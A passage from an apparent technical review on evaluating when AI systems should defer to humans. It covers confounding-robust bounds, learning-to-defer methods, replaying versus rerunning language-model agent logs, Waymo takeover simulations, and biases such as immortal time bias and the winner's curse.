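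*Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (Bruns-Smith and Zhou, 2023) uses regressions to calculate such worst-case averages when there are too many states to count, and demonstrates the method on hospital records of sepsis patients. *Sensitivity models and bounds under sequential unmeasured confounding in longitudinal studies* (Tan, 2023) extends Tan's own model to several periods.

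Hidden information that persists is harder to handle, and much of what clerks know is like this, such as whether a customer is honest. Kausik and colleagues prove that fitted evaluation can then be wrong by an amount proportional to the length of the task, even if $\Lambda = 1$, meaning that the choice of controller did not depend on the hidden factor. The error arises because the recorded state is no longer enough to predict what comes next. If the factor stays fixed for the whole task, however, they can recover the policy value by grouping trajectories that develop in similar ways. In a sepsis simulator, this clearly outperformed methods that ignored the hidden factor. A four-step refund is probably too short to sort this way, but an agent's 50-step task might be long enough.

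### Using the bounds to decide when to defer

Three recent methods use such limits to learn when a machine should defer. In all three, humans made every decision in the log, and the method must estimate how a machine's actions would have turned out. The human's private knowledge therefore biases only the machine's estimated value. The human's value is the average recorded outcome, provided she would decide as before.

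Gao and Yin (2025), in *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning*, build their objective on this difference. They minimize risk, but the same formula in terms of benefits is

$$V = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(s)\,(Y - c(s))\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(1-\phi(s))\; p_M(a \mid s)\; W\, Y\big],$$

where $\phi(s)$ is the probability of giving the case to the human, $c(s)$ is the cost of her time, and $W$ is one divided by the true probability of the recorded action. Only the second term contains the uncertain weights. The algorithm repeatedly finds the weights that make the new system look worst compared with a baseline policy, then adjusts $\phi$ and the machine's actions $p_M$ to improve that worst case.

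In Gao and Yin's toy example, half of the patients gain 2 if treated and nothing otherwise, while the other half gain nothing if treated and 1 otherwise. The doctor can partly tell the two groups apart and treats 80% of the first and 20% of the second, for an average gain of 1.2. The treated patients in the log gained 1.6 on average, so a machine that treats everyone appears to beat the doctor, although its true gain would be 1. With $\Lambda = 4$, the machine's lowest possible gain is also 1, so the cautious rule defers. Gao and Yin give 4 as the highest possible gain, which can't be right because no patient gains more than 2. The correct figure is 1.75, but the mistake doesn't affect the decision.

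They tested the method on synthetic data, credit applications, records from a stroke trial, and sentences labeled by five people. It did best when $\Lambda$ was set correctly. Setting it too high reduced the benefit. On the synthetic data, setting it too low left the method no better than methods that ignore hidden information. The lending and stroke results depend on simulated decision-makers and partly invented outcomes, so they show that the method works when the model of confounding is true, but they don't measure how much real loan officers or doctors know.

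Ghoummaid and Shalit, in *When to Act and When to Ask*, replace the weights with bounds on the average outcome of each action. If $Q^-(s,a)$ and $Q^+(s,a)$ are the lower and upper bounds, their method, CARED, assigns these costs:

$$C(\text{take } a) = Q^+(s, a') - Q^-(s, a), \qquad C(\text{defer}) = Q^-(s, a_i) - y_i.$$

In the first cost, $a'$ is the alternative to $a$, so the cost is the most that taking $a$ could lose on average. In the second cost, $y_i$ is the recorded outcome and $a_i$ is the action the human did not take. A classifier then learns which of the three choices has the lowest cost.

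Suppose the average outcome lies between 5 and 15 for action 0 and between 8 and 18 for action 1, and the human took action 1 with an outcome of 17. The loss is 15 − 8 = 7 for taking action 1, 18 − 5 = 13 for taking action 0, and 5 − 17 = −12 for deferring. Deferring can have a higher loss than repeating the human's action only if the recorded outcome falls below the lower bound for that action. These losses therefore favor deferral, and they don't include the human's time.

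The intervals come from Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Target for Learning to Defer Under Hidden Confounding*, who object that the cost of deferring changes too much with luck. With an outcome of 9 instead of 17, it would be −4. Their own method, CTLD, ignores the individual outcome and sets the target probability of deferral to the overlap of the two intervals divided by their combined length:

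$$\frac{|[8, 15]|}{|[5, 18]|} = \frac{7}{13} \approx 0.54.$$

The method also gives action 1 a probability of 0.61 and action 0 a probability of 0.39, and picks the largest of the three numbers. A rule that matched these targets exactly would take action 1 rather than defer, although action 1 could be 7 points worse.

The objection about luck is partly valid for small samples, but the recorded outcomes are also the only evidence of how good the human is. The overlap of the intervals measures how unsure the machine should be between two actions. It would be the same for an excellent doctor and a careless one whose records led to the same intervals.

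Both papers use Gao and Yin's synthetic design, with a true $\log \Lambda$ of 2.5, but their results for CARED conflict. Ghoummaid and Shalit report that it beat the human at every assumed $\Lambda$, while Li and colleagues report that it got much worse when the assumed $\Lambda$ was far from the true one. Each paper's results favor its own method, and differences in tuning could explain the conflict. Both papers also use data on premature infants, with real characteristics and simulated outcomes. Ghoummaid and Shalit made the expert perfect for 59% of the infants, and CARED did best when it deferred about 60% of cases. In Li and colleagues' version, CTLD achieved a higher value than CARED while deferring less than a third as often.

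These methods learn rules for single decisions, but an evaluator can also use their bounds to judge a fixed rule. In the toy example, the doctor's average gain is known to be 1.2, and the average gain of a machine that treats everyone lies between 1 and 1.75. Replacing the doctor would therefore change the average gain by between −0.2 and +0.55. If even the lower end were positive, the machine would have the higher average gain for any hidden information within the limit. The evaluator should calculate the bounds on cases not used to choose the rule.

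Some human decisions do not satisfy such a bound for any finite $\Lambda$. The clerk described earlier, for example, could hear which customers were honest, and she granted refunds to all of them and to nobody else. Her log therefore contains no information about what happens when a dishonest customer gets a refund.

### Bounds from right and wrong predictions

An evaluator can get bounds without choosing $\Lambda$ if the machine only advises and the correct answers eventually become known. In *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026) bound what a new model would achieve when a randomized trial has tested only older ones. People can use any private knowledge, because the method compares outcomes under different advice without modeling their decisions.

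It relies instead on three assumptions about how advice works. The first is that correct advice never leads to a worse outcome than wrong advice. The second is that people follow a model more closely if it has a better record, which helps when the model is right and harms when it is wrong. The third is that people act as if there were no model when its advice is neutral, such as deferring to the human. A trial can show that these assumptions are wrong. For example, the first is false if patients did worse with a model that was right than the same kind of patients did with a model that was wrong.

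The third assumption is doubtful for deferral. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians missed more treatments after a message told them the AI had deferred than when they worked without AI. Zhang and colleagues can drop this assumption, but the bounds may then be wider.

The method also works without a trial, by treating records from before the machine arrived as a group in which the model always deferred. Suppose clerks working alone succeed on 70% of cases. A new advisor would give correct advice in 30% of cases, where clerks alone succeed 60% of the time, and wrong advice in 10%, where they succeed 80% of the time. In the worst case, correct advice changes nothing and wrong advice makes clerks fail every case they would have gotten right, so the success rate falls by $0.1 \times 80 = 8$ points. In the best case, wrong advice does no harm and correct advice fixes every case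 clerks would have gotten wrong, so the rate rises by $0.3 \times 40 = 12$ points.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method in a simulation based on an experiment in which judges saw risk scores before setting bail. Outcomes ranged from 0 to 1, with credit for defendants who came to court and a small penalty for requiring bail. The last column gives the width of the bounds from an earlier method that did not account for whether individual predictions were correct.

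| Data available | Defendants the new model flags | Bounds | True value | Width (earlier method) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trial of an older model | 80% | 0.43 to 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.33 (0.70) |
| Trial of an older model | 46% | 0.62 to 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.12 (0.36) |
| No trial | 28% | 0.62 to 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.14 (0.28) |
| No trial | 80% | 0.35 to 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.45 (0.80) |

The bounds are much narrower than before, but without a trial they can't show that a model helps. The worst case for correct advice and the best case for wrong advice are both "no change", so the range always includes zero effect. The bounds can still show that the possible harm is small, which may be enough to justify a trial.

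### Who chooses Λ?

No log determines $\Lambda$. At the imaginary shop, the 74% and 22% are as consistent with a value of 1 as with a value of 4. Someone has to choose the value, and the choice can decide the result. A manager who wants to keep the clerks could choose 2 and report a benefit of at least 28 points, while one who wants to dismiss them could choose 4 and report that they may do harm.

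Namkoong and colleagues recommend asking experts, such as the doctors who made the decisions. People rarely think in odds ratios, so an evaluator might ask a clerk how many of ten salvageable cases she would take, and how many of ten hopeless ones. If she answered eight and two, $\Lambda$ would be 4. She may, however, overrate how well she can tell the two kinds of case apart.

To judge how large $\Lambda$ might be, the evaluator can leave out each recorded factor in turn and work out what $\Lambda$ would have been if nobody had recorded it. In the earlier example, the human took 20% of the easy cases and 80% of the hard ones, so leaving out difficulty gives a $\Lambda$ of 4. The evaluator can then argue about whether anything unrecorded could have mattered as much. Bruns-Smith and Zhou suggest that in large datasets the hidden factors probably matter less than the recorded ones. That is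 plausible when software triggers the handover, but less so when a clerk steps in because she noticed something the system had missed.

A past experiment can provide a minimum for $\Lambda$. Suppose the shop once gave clerks a random sample of the hard cases and they succeeded on 50%. They succeeded on 74% of the cases they chose, so they would have succeeded on only 26% of those they left to the machine. $\Lambda$ was therefore at least 74/26, or about 2.8. The shop doesn't need $\Lambda$ for the period of the experiment, because it has the answer directly, but the figure is a reasonable starting point for a similar desk that has never randomized.

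Ghoummaid and Shalit also propose adjusting $\Lambda$ until the system defers as many cases as the staff can handle. This is a practical way to pick a rule, but choosing $\Lambda$ this way gives no valid bound on how well the rule performs.

The evaluator can report the value of $\Lambda$ at which the conclusion breaks down instead of defending a single value. Namkoong and colleagues do this with their figure of 5.6. For the 1,000 hard cases, salvageable and hopeless together, the lower bound on the human's benefit reaches zero when $\Lambda$ is about 3.4. The claim that the human helps is therefore safe unless her hidden knowledge could raise her chance of taking a case from 50% to more than 77%, or lower it to less than 23%. Someone who knows the desk can dispute that statement without knowing statistics.

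$\Lambda$ can also vary. Gao and Yin allow a separate value for each human, since a loan officer who visits applicants learns more than one who reads forms. The shop could likewise set $\Lambda$ to 1 wherever software alone decided who acted, and to a larger value wherever a clerk could step in. The larger value must apply to the steps the clerk chose to leave to the machine as well as those she took, so the log must record when a clerk was watching.

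## Can a language-model agent's log be replayed, or must the task be run again?

Hidden knowledge is less of a problem when both controllers are programs, because an evaluator can restore a task to a recorded step, let the other program take over and observe the result. But each branching rollout requires running the agent to the end of the task. Many evaluators instead use replay, which scores a new rule by looking up recorded outputs.

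### Looking up the other model's answer

Replay is sound for single questions but not for conversations. In the kettle refund, the machine asked for a photograph at step 2. If another model had offered a replacement kettle instead, the customer would have responded to the offer rather than sending a photograph at step 3. Replay that swaps in the new message and keeps the rest of the log would score a conversation in which the customer answers the offer with a photograph.

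Some evaluators have complete logs of both models working alone on the same request, so they can use the second model's final result to predict what would happen if it took over partway. This assumes that a model does as well with work it takes over from another model as with its own, which Ganz and colleagues found to be false for programming tasks.

### Why weights fail on free text

Reweighting rarely helps if the second model never acted in the log, because, as with the replaced machine earlier, each step's weight includes the probability that the second model would write the recorded message, divided by the probability that the original model would.

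Those ratios become extreme within a single message. Suppose the old model gave each word of a 40-word message a probability of 0.8, and the new model gives each word 0.6. The ratio for that step is $0.75^{40}$, or about 1 in 100,000. Messages typical of the new model would get huge weights, but the log contains almost none of them. If the old model always picks its most likely next word, as in many tests, overlap fails wherever the new model would write anything else.

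In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) measured the ratios for whole tasks on four benchmarks. The ratios reached a factor of about $10^{15}$ on simulated household chores for agents that took half their actions at random.

### What changed when the model changed

Gonuguntla compared replay with real continuations. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of reported bugs in open-source software that an agent has to fix, here by running commands. A small model, Qwen3-4B, and a larger one, Qwen3-14B, first worked alone for up to 50 steps per task. Gonuguntla then went back to the points 30% and 70% of the way through each run and continued from there:

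1. Start a fresh copy of the software environment and repeat the recorded commands up to that point.
2. Give the next model the recorded conversation.
3. Let the other model finish the task, and separately let the same model finish it as a control.

The experiment covered six sets of 30 runs, about 900 runs including continuations. The environments were restored almost perfectly, with only one of 11,702 repeated commands returning a different code than in the log. The table shows how many of the remaining steps in the old log were still valid, meaning that every command since the fork had matched.

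| Change of model | Fork | Valid steps, same model continues | Valid steps, other model continues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small to large | 30% | 27% | 3% |
| Small to large | 70% | 63% | 34% |
| Large to small | 30% | 74% | 8% |
| Large to small | 70% | 86% | 39% |

About three quarters of the early swaps departed from the log at the first command. The measure is strict, since a harmless difference in how a model writes a command invalidates everything after it. But the controls were measured the same way, so the gap between the last two columns reflects the change of model.

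The controls also show that replaying the same model may not reproduce its log. The small model departed from its own log in more than 90% of control runs, even though it was set to always choose the most likely next word. The larger model did so in about half. Gonuguntla attributes the difference to the compressed number formats in which the server ran the two models. But the models also differ in size, so the experiment cannot show that the format was the cause.

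The larger model took over and fixed the bug in three runs where the small model had failed alone. In two runs, the small model took over and failed where the larger one had succeeded alone. The outcome did not change in any of the 359 controls.

Gonuguntla then tested whether replay could predict these results from the second model's own complete run on the same task. The predictions were right 97% to 100% of the time, but only because nearly every run failed. Replay missed all three rescues and predicted two successes that did not happen. Always predicting failure would also have missed the rescues, but it would have been right about the other two runs.

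Those five cases appear to come from only three tasks, so they show that replay can fail, but not how often. The two models came from one family, had limited memory for the conversation and solved only 0% to 3% of tasks alone. Better models might issue quite different commands and still fix the same bugs. Replay could then predict the outcomes well even if it got nearly every intermediate step wrong. Gonuguntla did not test whether replay would lead an evaluator to choose the wrong switching rule.

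The step limit may also have affected the results. In one set of 30 tasks, the larger model ran out of steps without submitting a fix in 24 runs, compared with 17 for the smaller one. A tight limit could therefore make a handover to the stronger model look less useful than it would be with more steps.

### When a rerun gives the right answer

A branching rollout is reliable only if restoring the record restores everything that affects what comes next. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, define this condition for teams of language-model agents that pass messages to each other. Let $\tau_{<t}$ be the record before step $t$ and $S_t$ the complete true state. For every message $a$ that the evaluator might insert, the condition requires

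$$P\big(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(a_t = a),\, \tau_{<t}\big) = P\big(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(a_t = a),\, S_t\big),$$

where "do" means that the evaluator inserts the message instead of waiting for an agent to choose it. The original condition also covers all later messages, not just the outcome $Y$.

The condition holds if the log contains everything later steps depend on, including tool results and the agents' memories. If a random component is missing, the evaluator can draw it again from the same distribution, which adds noise but no bias. If something relevant is neither recorded nor redrawn, the condition may not hold. At the refund desk, the shop can restore the conversation and a copy of the order database, but it cannot return the customer to their earlier state.

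Even a perfect restoration leaves the luck of each run. If an evaluator runs each of two controllers $c$ times from the same step, the variance of the estimated difference is

$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{c},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the outcome between runs. This is the two-option case of a formula that Chen and colleagues derive and check against simulated teams of up to ten agents. If both controllers succeed about half the time, four runs each give a standard error of 35 percentage points. Getting that down to 5 points takes 200 runs each. An average over many steps is much cheaper, because one run per controller from each of 1,000 different steps gives a standard error of about 2 points.

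Running the alternatives also worked much better than predicting their results. In one test, one agent wrote a plan and another wrote the solution. With four runs per plan, the ranking of alternative plans correlated at 0.69 with a reference ranking based on 16 runs. Two such references correlated at 0.73 with each other, so 0.69 was close to the best possible. A prediction model trained on the same runs reached only 0.29.

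### Intervening at every step

Gonuguntla tested two points in each run, while Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, tested every step except the last. They took 1,864 runs by two agents, built on the models Gemma and Qwen, in three simulated settings: household chores, an online store, and AppWorld, where the agent writes code to operate phone-style apps. At each step they tried four interventions and let the agent finish, which produced about 82,000 continuations.

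Each intervention inserts one message. The agent's own model may reflect on its progress, a critic may check the work in a copy of the environment, a stronger model may write the next action, or an adviser may give guidance based on notes about past failures. The agent then carries on by itself. For intervention $m$ at step $t$ of run $\tau$, the stepwise outcome table records the change in the final score:

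$$\Delta_m(\tau, t) = S(\tau^{m,t}) - S(\tau).$$

In AppWorld, Li and colleagues combined 14 measures of the agent's uncertainty, such as how much probability it gave to the words it wrote, and identified failing runs moderately well. When a failed run was compared with a successful one, the combined measure was higher for the failed run about 73% of the time for Gemma and 71% for Qwen, compared with 50% for guessing.

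Uncertainty was much worse at locating the step where help would be useful. The best single measure, which came from asking the model whether its own action was right, had a median rank correlation of only 0.15 with the benefit of guidance at each step. The same measure was among the worst at detecting failing runs. Help tended to do the most good in the middle of a run, but the first step that a judge marked as wrong was usually in the last third. A rule that hands over control only after a visible mistake may therefore do so too late.

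Noise may partly explain the weak correlation between uncertainty and benefit. Each entry in the table seems to rest on a single continuation, and a lucky run can make a useless intervention look helpful. The same noise would lower the measured agreement between the four interventions on where to help, which was very low, with rank correlations of 0.02 to 0.19 within a run.

Intervening at a random step of a successful AppWorld run lowered its score by up to 0.14 on average for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen, depending on the intervention. A successful run already has the maximum score of 1, so its score can't rise. Suppose an agent succeeds 70% of the time on every task, and an evaluator reruns each task from the start without changing anything. On average, the success rate would fall from 100% to 70% on tasks the agent had passed and rise from 0% to 70% on tasks it had failed, although the agent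 was no better or worse. Li and colleagues removed most of this randomness by having the models choose the most likely next word, but Gonuguntla found in controls that some can remain.

Li and colleagues check for this by also rerunning from the same step with no message. They trained a monitor on the table to decide when and where to intervene, and it raised Gemma's success rate on household chores from 74.5% to 85.2%. After they subtracted the gain from rerunning without a message, 5.0 of the 10.7 points remained, so more than half of the apparent benefit came from having another try. An evaluator who compares a rescued run only with the original failure would credit the whole gain to the help.

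Their monitor beat the unmodified agent in all 12 combinations of setting, agent and timing, by 7.8 points on average. Intervening in every Qwen run in AppWorld lowered performance by 9.9 points, so the choice of when to intervene mattered a great deal. With Gemma, monitors that called the stronger model gained 1.5 to 5.5 points, while those that gave guidance from past failures gained 4.5 to 10.7. The stronger model wrote one action, whereas the guidance stayed in the agent's conversation until the end. The stronger model's results correspond to a clerk who takes one step and hands the task back, so they may be a poor guide to what happens when a clerk finishes the job.

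### A simulator learned from the log

When nobody can restore the real environment, an evaluator can train a model to imitate it. Liu and colleagues do this for language-model agents with a method called ADWM. It learns from logged runs how the environment responds to actions, then lets a new agent act in the learned version:

1. Convert the current observation, such as a web page, into a list of numbers.
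2. Translate the numbers into a form that the new agent's model can read, and let it choose an action.
3. Start from random numbers and remove the noise in stages to produce the next observation.
4. Predict the reward and whether the task has ended, and otherwise repeat from step 2.

The average total reward over many simulated runs estimates the policy's value. The third step uses a diffusion model, a method best known for generating images. It produces the whole observation at once, so an early wrong word cannot cause errors in the rest of a page, but errors can still build up from one step of a run to the next.

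If $h_t$ is the history, $a_t$ the action and $o_{t+1}$ the next observation, the simulator draws from

$$q(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t) \;\propto\; p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t)\; p(a_t \mid o_{t+1}, h_t)^{\omega}\; C(o_{t+1})^{\eta}.$$

With $\omega = 1$, the first two factors give the ordinary prediction of what follows the action. The factor $C$ gives more weight to observations that tend to lead to actions the new agent would also choose. This biases the simulation towards situations that suit the new agent, whereas a real environment's response does not depend on which agent acts next.

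For example, suppose half of the customers are calm after the machine's reply and half are angry. The new agent assigns the logged continuations an average probability of 0.4 for calm customers and 0.1 for angry ones. At full strength ($\omega = \eta = 1$), the formula would make 80% of the simulated customers calm. Liu and colleagues say that the formula at full strength recovers the new agent's true distribution of runs if the model of the log is perfect. By their own equation for the weights, this also requires dividing by the old agent's probabilities, a step they leave out.

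The method nevertheless ranked agents fairly well. In five of the six tests, Liu and colleagues took one trained agent and replaced 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its actions with random ones. The sixth test did this for two agents together. They compared the estimated ranking with the true one, where a correlation of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance:

| Method | Average rank correlation | Lowest |
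| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned simulator | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Self-normalized weights | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.10 | −0.21 |
| Doubly robust | −0.15 | −0.90 |
| Ordinary weights | −0.61 | −0.90 |

Most tests ranked only five versions, so the uncertainty is large. The 95% interval for the lowest correlation runs from −0.91 to 1.00. The tests were also easy in one respect, because anyone who assumed that more random actions make an agent worse could probably have ranked the versions about as well without any data. A shop choosing between two sensible switching rules needs to know whether they differ by a few points, and rank correlations do not show whether the estimated values are accurate enough to detect such a difference.

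The method would also be difficult to apply to shared control, because a clerk could not read the simulated conversation or reply to it. The simulated observations are lists of numbers translated for a particular language model, and the steering requires access to that model's probabilities.

### If the safety driver had not taken over

Waymo's simulation of its test cars, described at the start, involved real human takeovers. Schwall and colleagues report that the cars drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix with an operator in the driver's seat and 65,000 without one. The cars had 20 real contacts with other vehicles, cyclists or pedestrians, and simulation predicted 27 more if the operators had not taken over. In two of the real contacts, the operator had taken over before the impact, and the simulation predicted a more severe impact without the takeover. The published totals of 18 real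 and 29 simulated contacts count those two as simulated.

On these figures, the operators prevented 27 contacts, about one per 226,000 miles, and made two milder. This is a rare estimate of the benefit of real handovers to a human, but it depends on assumptions about how other people would have reacted. In one case, a driver was coming the wrong way down the road late at night. Schwall and colleagues assumed that this driver was too impaired or tired to react, so in the simulation Waymo's car stopped and the other car hit it at 29 miles per hour.

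Their model also gives one fixed reaction to each situation, although real drivers vary. The 29 simulated contacts made up fewer than 0.1% of takeovers, so there were more than 29,000 takeovers. If each of the other takeovers had a 0.1% chance of a contact, perhaps because someone nearby was looking at a phone, they would add about 29 expected contacts and roughly double the total. Some of the simulated contacts might instead have been near misses. Schwall and colleagues suggest giving each takeover a probability of contact instead of a yes or no.

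Later work also simulated the human. Waymo (2022) compared its software with NIEON, a model of an attentive human driver, and reported that the software avoided collisions at least as well. This addresses the opposite gap in the log, which is what a human would have done while the machine was driving.

Once its cars operated without anyone at the wheel, Waymo could simply count crashes. Through December 2025, they drove 170.7 million driverless miles with 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below the benchmark of 3.90 for human drivers in the same areas. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an 80% reduction in an earlier comparison at 7.1 million miles. The benchmark includes a correction for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without it, the reduction would still be about 73%.

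These figures compare the machine alone with ordinary human drivers, so they do not measure what an operator ready to take over would add. Zoox could not collect takeover data with its robotaxi, which has no steering wheel or pedals. According to Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026), the company relied on simulation and data analysis, whereas Waymo had driven millions of supervised miles.

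### Nobody can copy a clerk

The agent experiments switch between models or insert messages written by models. They show how much a task can change after a handover, but not what a clerk would do after taking over. Repeating the stepwise outcome table with clerks as the single intervention would take about 20,500 human steps, or 82,000 euros at 4 euros each. A bigger obstacle than the cost is that a clerk who sees the kettle refund a second time remembers the first.

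The shop can still estimate an average effect by never giving the same clerk the same task twice. If it picks 500 steps at random and runs one human and one machine continuation from each, the standard error is about 3 points. The shop can't reset the real customer any more than it can reset the clerk, so it also needs a stand-in for the customer, such as an actor or a language model. The estimate would then depend on how realistically the stand-in behaved.

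A language model could also simulate the clerk, using her past decisions as examples. This is much harder than simulating a driver for a few seconds. Waymo's reaction models mainly had to capture how quickly people respond and how hard they brake or swerve, and Waymo calibrated them on recorded collisions and near misses. A clerk can write anything, and the task may continue for dozens of steps. A simulated clerk also lacks anything the real clerk knew that wasn't in the log, such as the news about the faulty kettles. If the same model is used for both the clerk and the machine, deferral will appear to have almost no effect.

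A simulated clerk should match real clerks' success rate with each type of customer, not just their overall rate. In the earlier two-step example, clerks who finished a conversation succeeded with 95% of calm customers and 60% of angry ones, while the machine succeeded with 90% and 40%. If the two groups are equally large, a simulated clerk who succeeds with 77.5% of each has the right overall rate. But for a rule that defers only angry customers, the simulated gain would be 37.5 percentage points per deferred customer, when the true gain is 20.

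To validate a simulated clerk, the shop could send a random sample of tasks to real clerks, with the real handover message and the usual workload, and give the simulated clerk the same tasks. It would then compare their actions, final outcomes and gains over the machine, separately for each group of tasks that the target rule treats differently. With 400 tasks in a group, the standard error of the real clerks' success rate is at most 2.5 percentage points. The shop can then correct the simulated results by the average difference between real and simulated results, as in the robot tests that combined many simulated trials with a few real ones.

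A simulated clerk who passes this test may still fail under a new rule, because the rule sends her different customers and more of them. A better test is to use the simulation to predict the result of a rule that wasn't used to build it, then run that rule on a small share of real tasks. If the prediction is close, the shop has some reason to trust the simulation for similar rules, but much less reason to trust it for a rule that doubles the clerks' workload.

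## Why do evaluations tend to overstate what deferral is worth?

Suppose the shop tries its new rule on a share of real refunds and gains 1 percentage point, although the estimate from the log was 5. Hidden confounding can cause this gap, but so can simpler mistakes in counting successes, comparing runs and choosing rules. Most of these mistakes make deferral look better than it is, and an evaluator can check for them before the rule goes live.

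### Handovers that count as successes

The crudest mistake is to count a task as solved as soon as the machine passes it to a person. If the machine defers 20% of cases and the human gets 80% of those right, the reported success rate is 4 percentage points too high. The error equals the share of cases deferred times the human's failure rate on them.

This error favors rules that defer more. In the earlier example with easy and hard cases, a rule that gives the human all the hard cases succeeds 75% of the time but would score 95%. A rule that gives her every case would score 100%.

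Milder versions are easier to miss. An evaluator who leaves deferred cases out of the average would report the machine's success rate on easy cases, 90%, for the same rule. One who uses the human's average over all cases, 77.5%, instead of her 60% on hard cases would report about 84%.

The remedy is to link each handover to the task's final outcome. A quick test is to score a rule that defers everything, because its score should match what humans actually achieve when they handle everything.

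### Runs that lasted long enough for a handover

Comparing runs with and without a handover is misleading even if the handovers were random. For example, an agent might make 1,000 runs, of which 300 fail before step 10. At step 10, a coin flip determines whether a clerk takes over each remaining run, and the clerk performs as well as the machine.

| What happened | Runs | Successes |
| --- | --- | --- |
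| Failed before step 10 | 300 | 0 |
| Clerk took over at step 10 | 350 | 245 |
| Machine continued | 350 | 245 |

Runs with a handover succeed 70% of the time. The other 650 runs succeed only 38% of the time, because they include all the early failures. The useless handover therefore appears to add 32 percentage points to the success rate.

Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias, because a patient has to survive until a treatment starts to count as treated. Catalog of Bias' *Immortal time bias* traces the earliest example to Gail's 1972 study of heart transplants. *Immortal time bias in pharmaco-epidemiology* (2008) shows that the bias in the ratio of event rates grows in proportion to the length of the immortal time. The same bias arises if an evaluator counts failures per step. If each clerk in the table works for ten steps after each handover, her 105 failures amount to 3 per 100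 steps. Counting the nine machine steps before each handover as hers lowers the rate to 1.6.

The remedy is to compare rules from a common start. "Never hand over" and "hand over at step 10" are identical until step 10, so the 300 early failures count as failures for both. Of the 700 runs that reached step 10, 350 followed each rule, so each run gets a weight of 2 to stand for all 700. Both rules then succeed in 490 of 1,000 runs, or 49%. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes a general version called clone-censor-weight. The analyst copies each patient into every treatment strategy that fits the data so far, drops a copy when the patient departs from its strategy, and reweights the copies that remain.

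A simpler option is landmark analysis, which *Methodological biases in observational hospital studies of COVID-19 treatment effectiveness* recommends among other methods. The evaluator picks a fixed step, keeps only the runs still going at that step, and groups them by who is in control then. In the table, this gives 70% for both groups.

The mistake is common and can be large. In one example that Hansford and colleagues cite, a naive analysis suggested that a chemotherapy for ovarian cancer cut the rate of bad outcomes by 44%. An analysis with a proper starting point suggested a 12% increase (95% interval −4% to +28%), consistent with the results of a randomized trial. They also cite a review of 200 observational drug studies, over 75% of which had at least one avoidable bias of this general kind.

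A related mistake is to sample tasks that clerks are already handling, which leaves out tasks that failed soon after the handover. Hansford and colleagues give the example of hormone therapy. A study that included women already taking it suggested a lower risk of heart disease, but a randomized trial found a higher one. Other researchers also found a higher risk when they used the first study's data to compare women starting the therapy with women not starting it.

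For agents, the bias can also make deferral look worse than it is, because a run may end early by succeeding. If the 300 early runs had all succeeded, and the remaining runs succeeded 40% of the time whoever finished them, the useless handover would appear to lower the success rate by 28 points.

### The best of twenty rules

Evaluators usually try many rules on the same log and report the best. Suppose they try 20 that are no better than the current one, and each estimated gain has a standard error of 2 points. If the errors are independent, the best rule will look about 3.7 points better on average. There is also a 40% chance that at least one will look significantly better at the usual 5% level. The overstatement is smaller when the rules make many of the same decisions, because their errors are similar. With a correlation of 0.5 between the estimates, the best would look about 2.6 points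 better.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that the option with the highest estimated value falls short of that estimate on average, even when every estimate is unbiased. They recommend shrinking the estimates with Bayesian methods. If the true gains of deferral rules vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1 point, an estimated gain of 4 points with a standard error of 2 shrinks to 0.8.

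Another remedy is to score the chosen rule on separate data. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) does this by reweighting recorded outcomes held out from training. Many evaluators instead score the rule with a second outcome model, which may not be enough.

Suppose the machine succeeds on 55% of requests that mention a lawyer and clerks succeed on 45%, but clerks handled only a few of these requests in the log. A model that falls back on general averages where data are scarce might predict a 65% success rate for clerks. The learned rule then sends these requests to clerks, for an expected gain of 10 points. A second model, fitted to the other half of the log, makes the same error and appears to confirm the gain, although the rule actually loses 10 points on these requests.

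Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show that this can happen even with random assignment, accurate predictions and separate samples. They simulated assigning refugees to cities so that no policy could beat random assignment. Outcome models still gave estimated employment gains of about 60%. Published studies of the real problem had reported gains of 22% to 75%. Of 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven decisions, 53 relied on such models.

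Bastani and colleagues conclude that nobody should rely on a model alone for evaluation. They prefer weighting, but it can be too noisy to be useful for long tasks. A doubly robust estimate is a good compromise when the log records the handover probabilities.

### Predicted failure is not benefit

A system that defers whenever the machine is likely to fail will also defer requests that nobody could have completed. Suppose the machine would have failed on 70 of 100 deferred requests. An evaluator who reports 70 prevented failures assumes that the clerk who takes over never fails. If she fails on 60, deferral prevented only 10 failures on balance.

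Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) show in *The Intervention Paradox* that predicting failures accurately doesn't guarantee that intervening will help. They trained a small critic model to predict whether an agent's run would fail. In 94% of comparisons, it gave a higher risk score to a step from a failing run than to one from a successful run. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On questions that required combining facts from several articles, one agent's success rate fell from 64% to 38.5% even in the best of four settings. Another agent's stayed at 70.3% in its best setting.

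If $p$ is the share of runs that fail without help, $r$ the share of those that the intervention rescues, and $d$ the share of successful runs that it spoils, the success rate changes by

$$p\,r - (1-p)\,d.$$

The intervention therefore helps only if $p > d/(r+d)$. Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating these rates in a pilot of 50 tasks. In their pilot on simulated household chores, $r$ was 12% and $d$ was 56%, so the intervention would help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. The agent failed 89% of the time, for which the formula gives a gain of 4.5 points.

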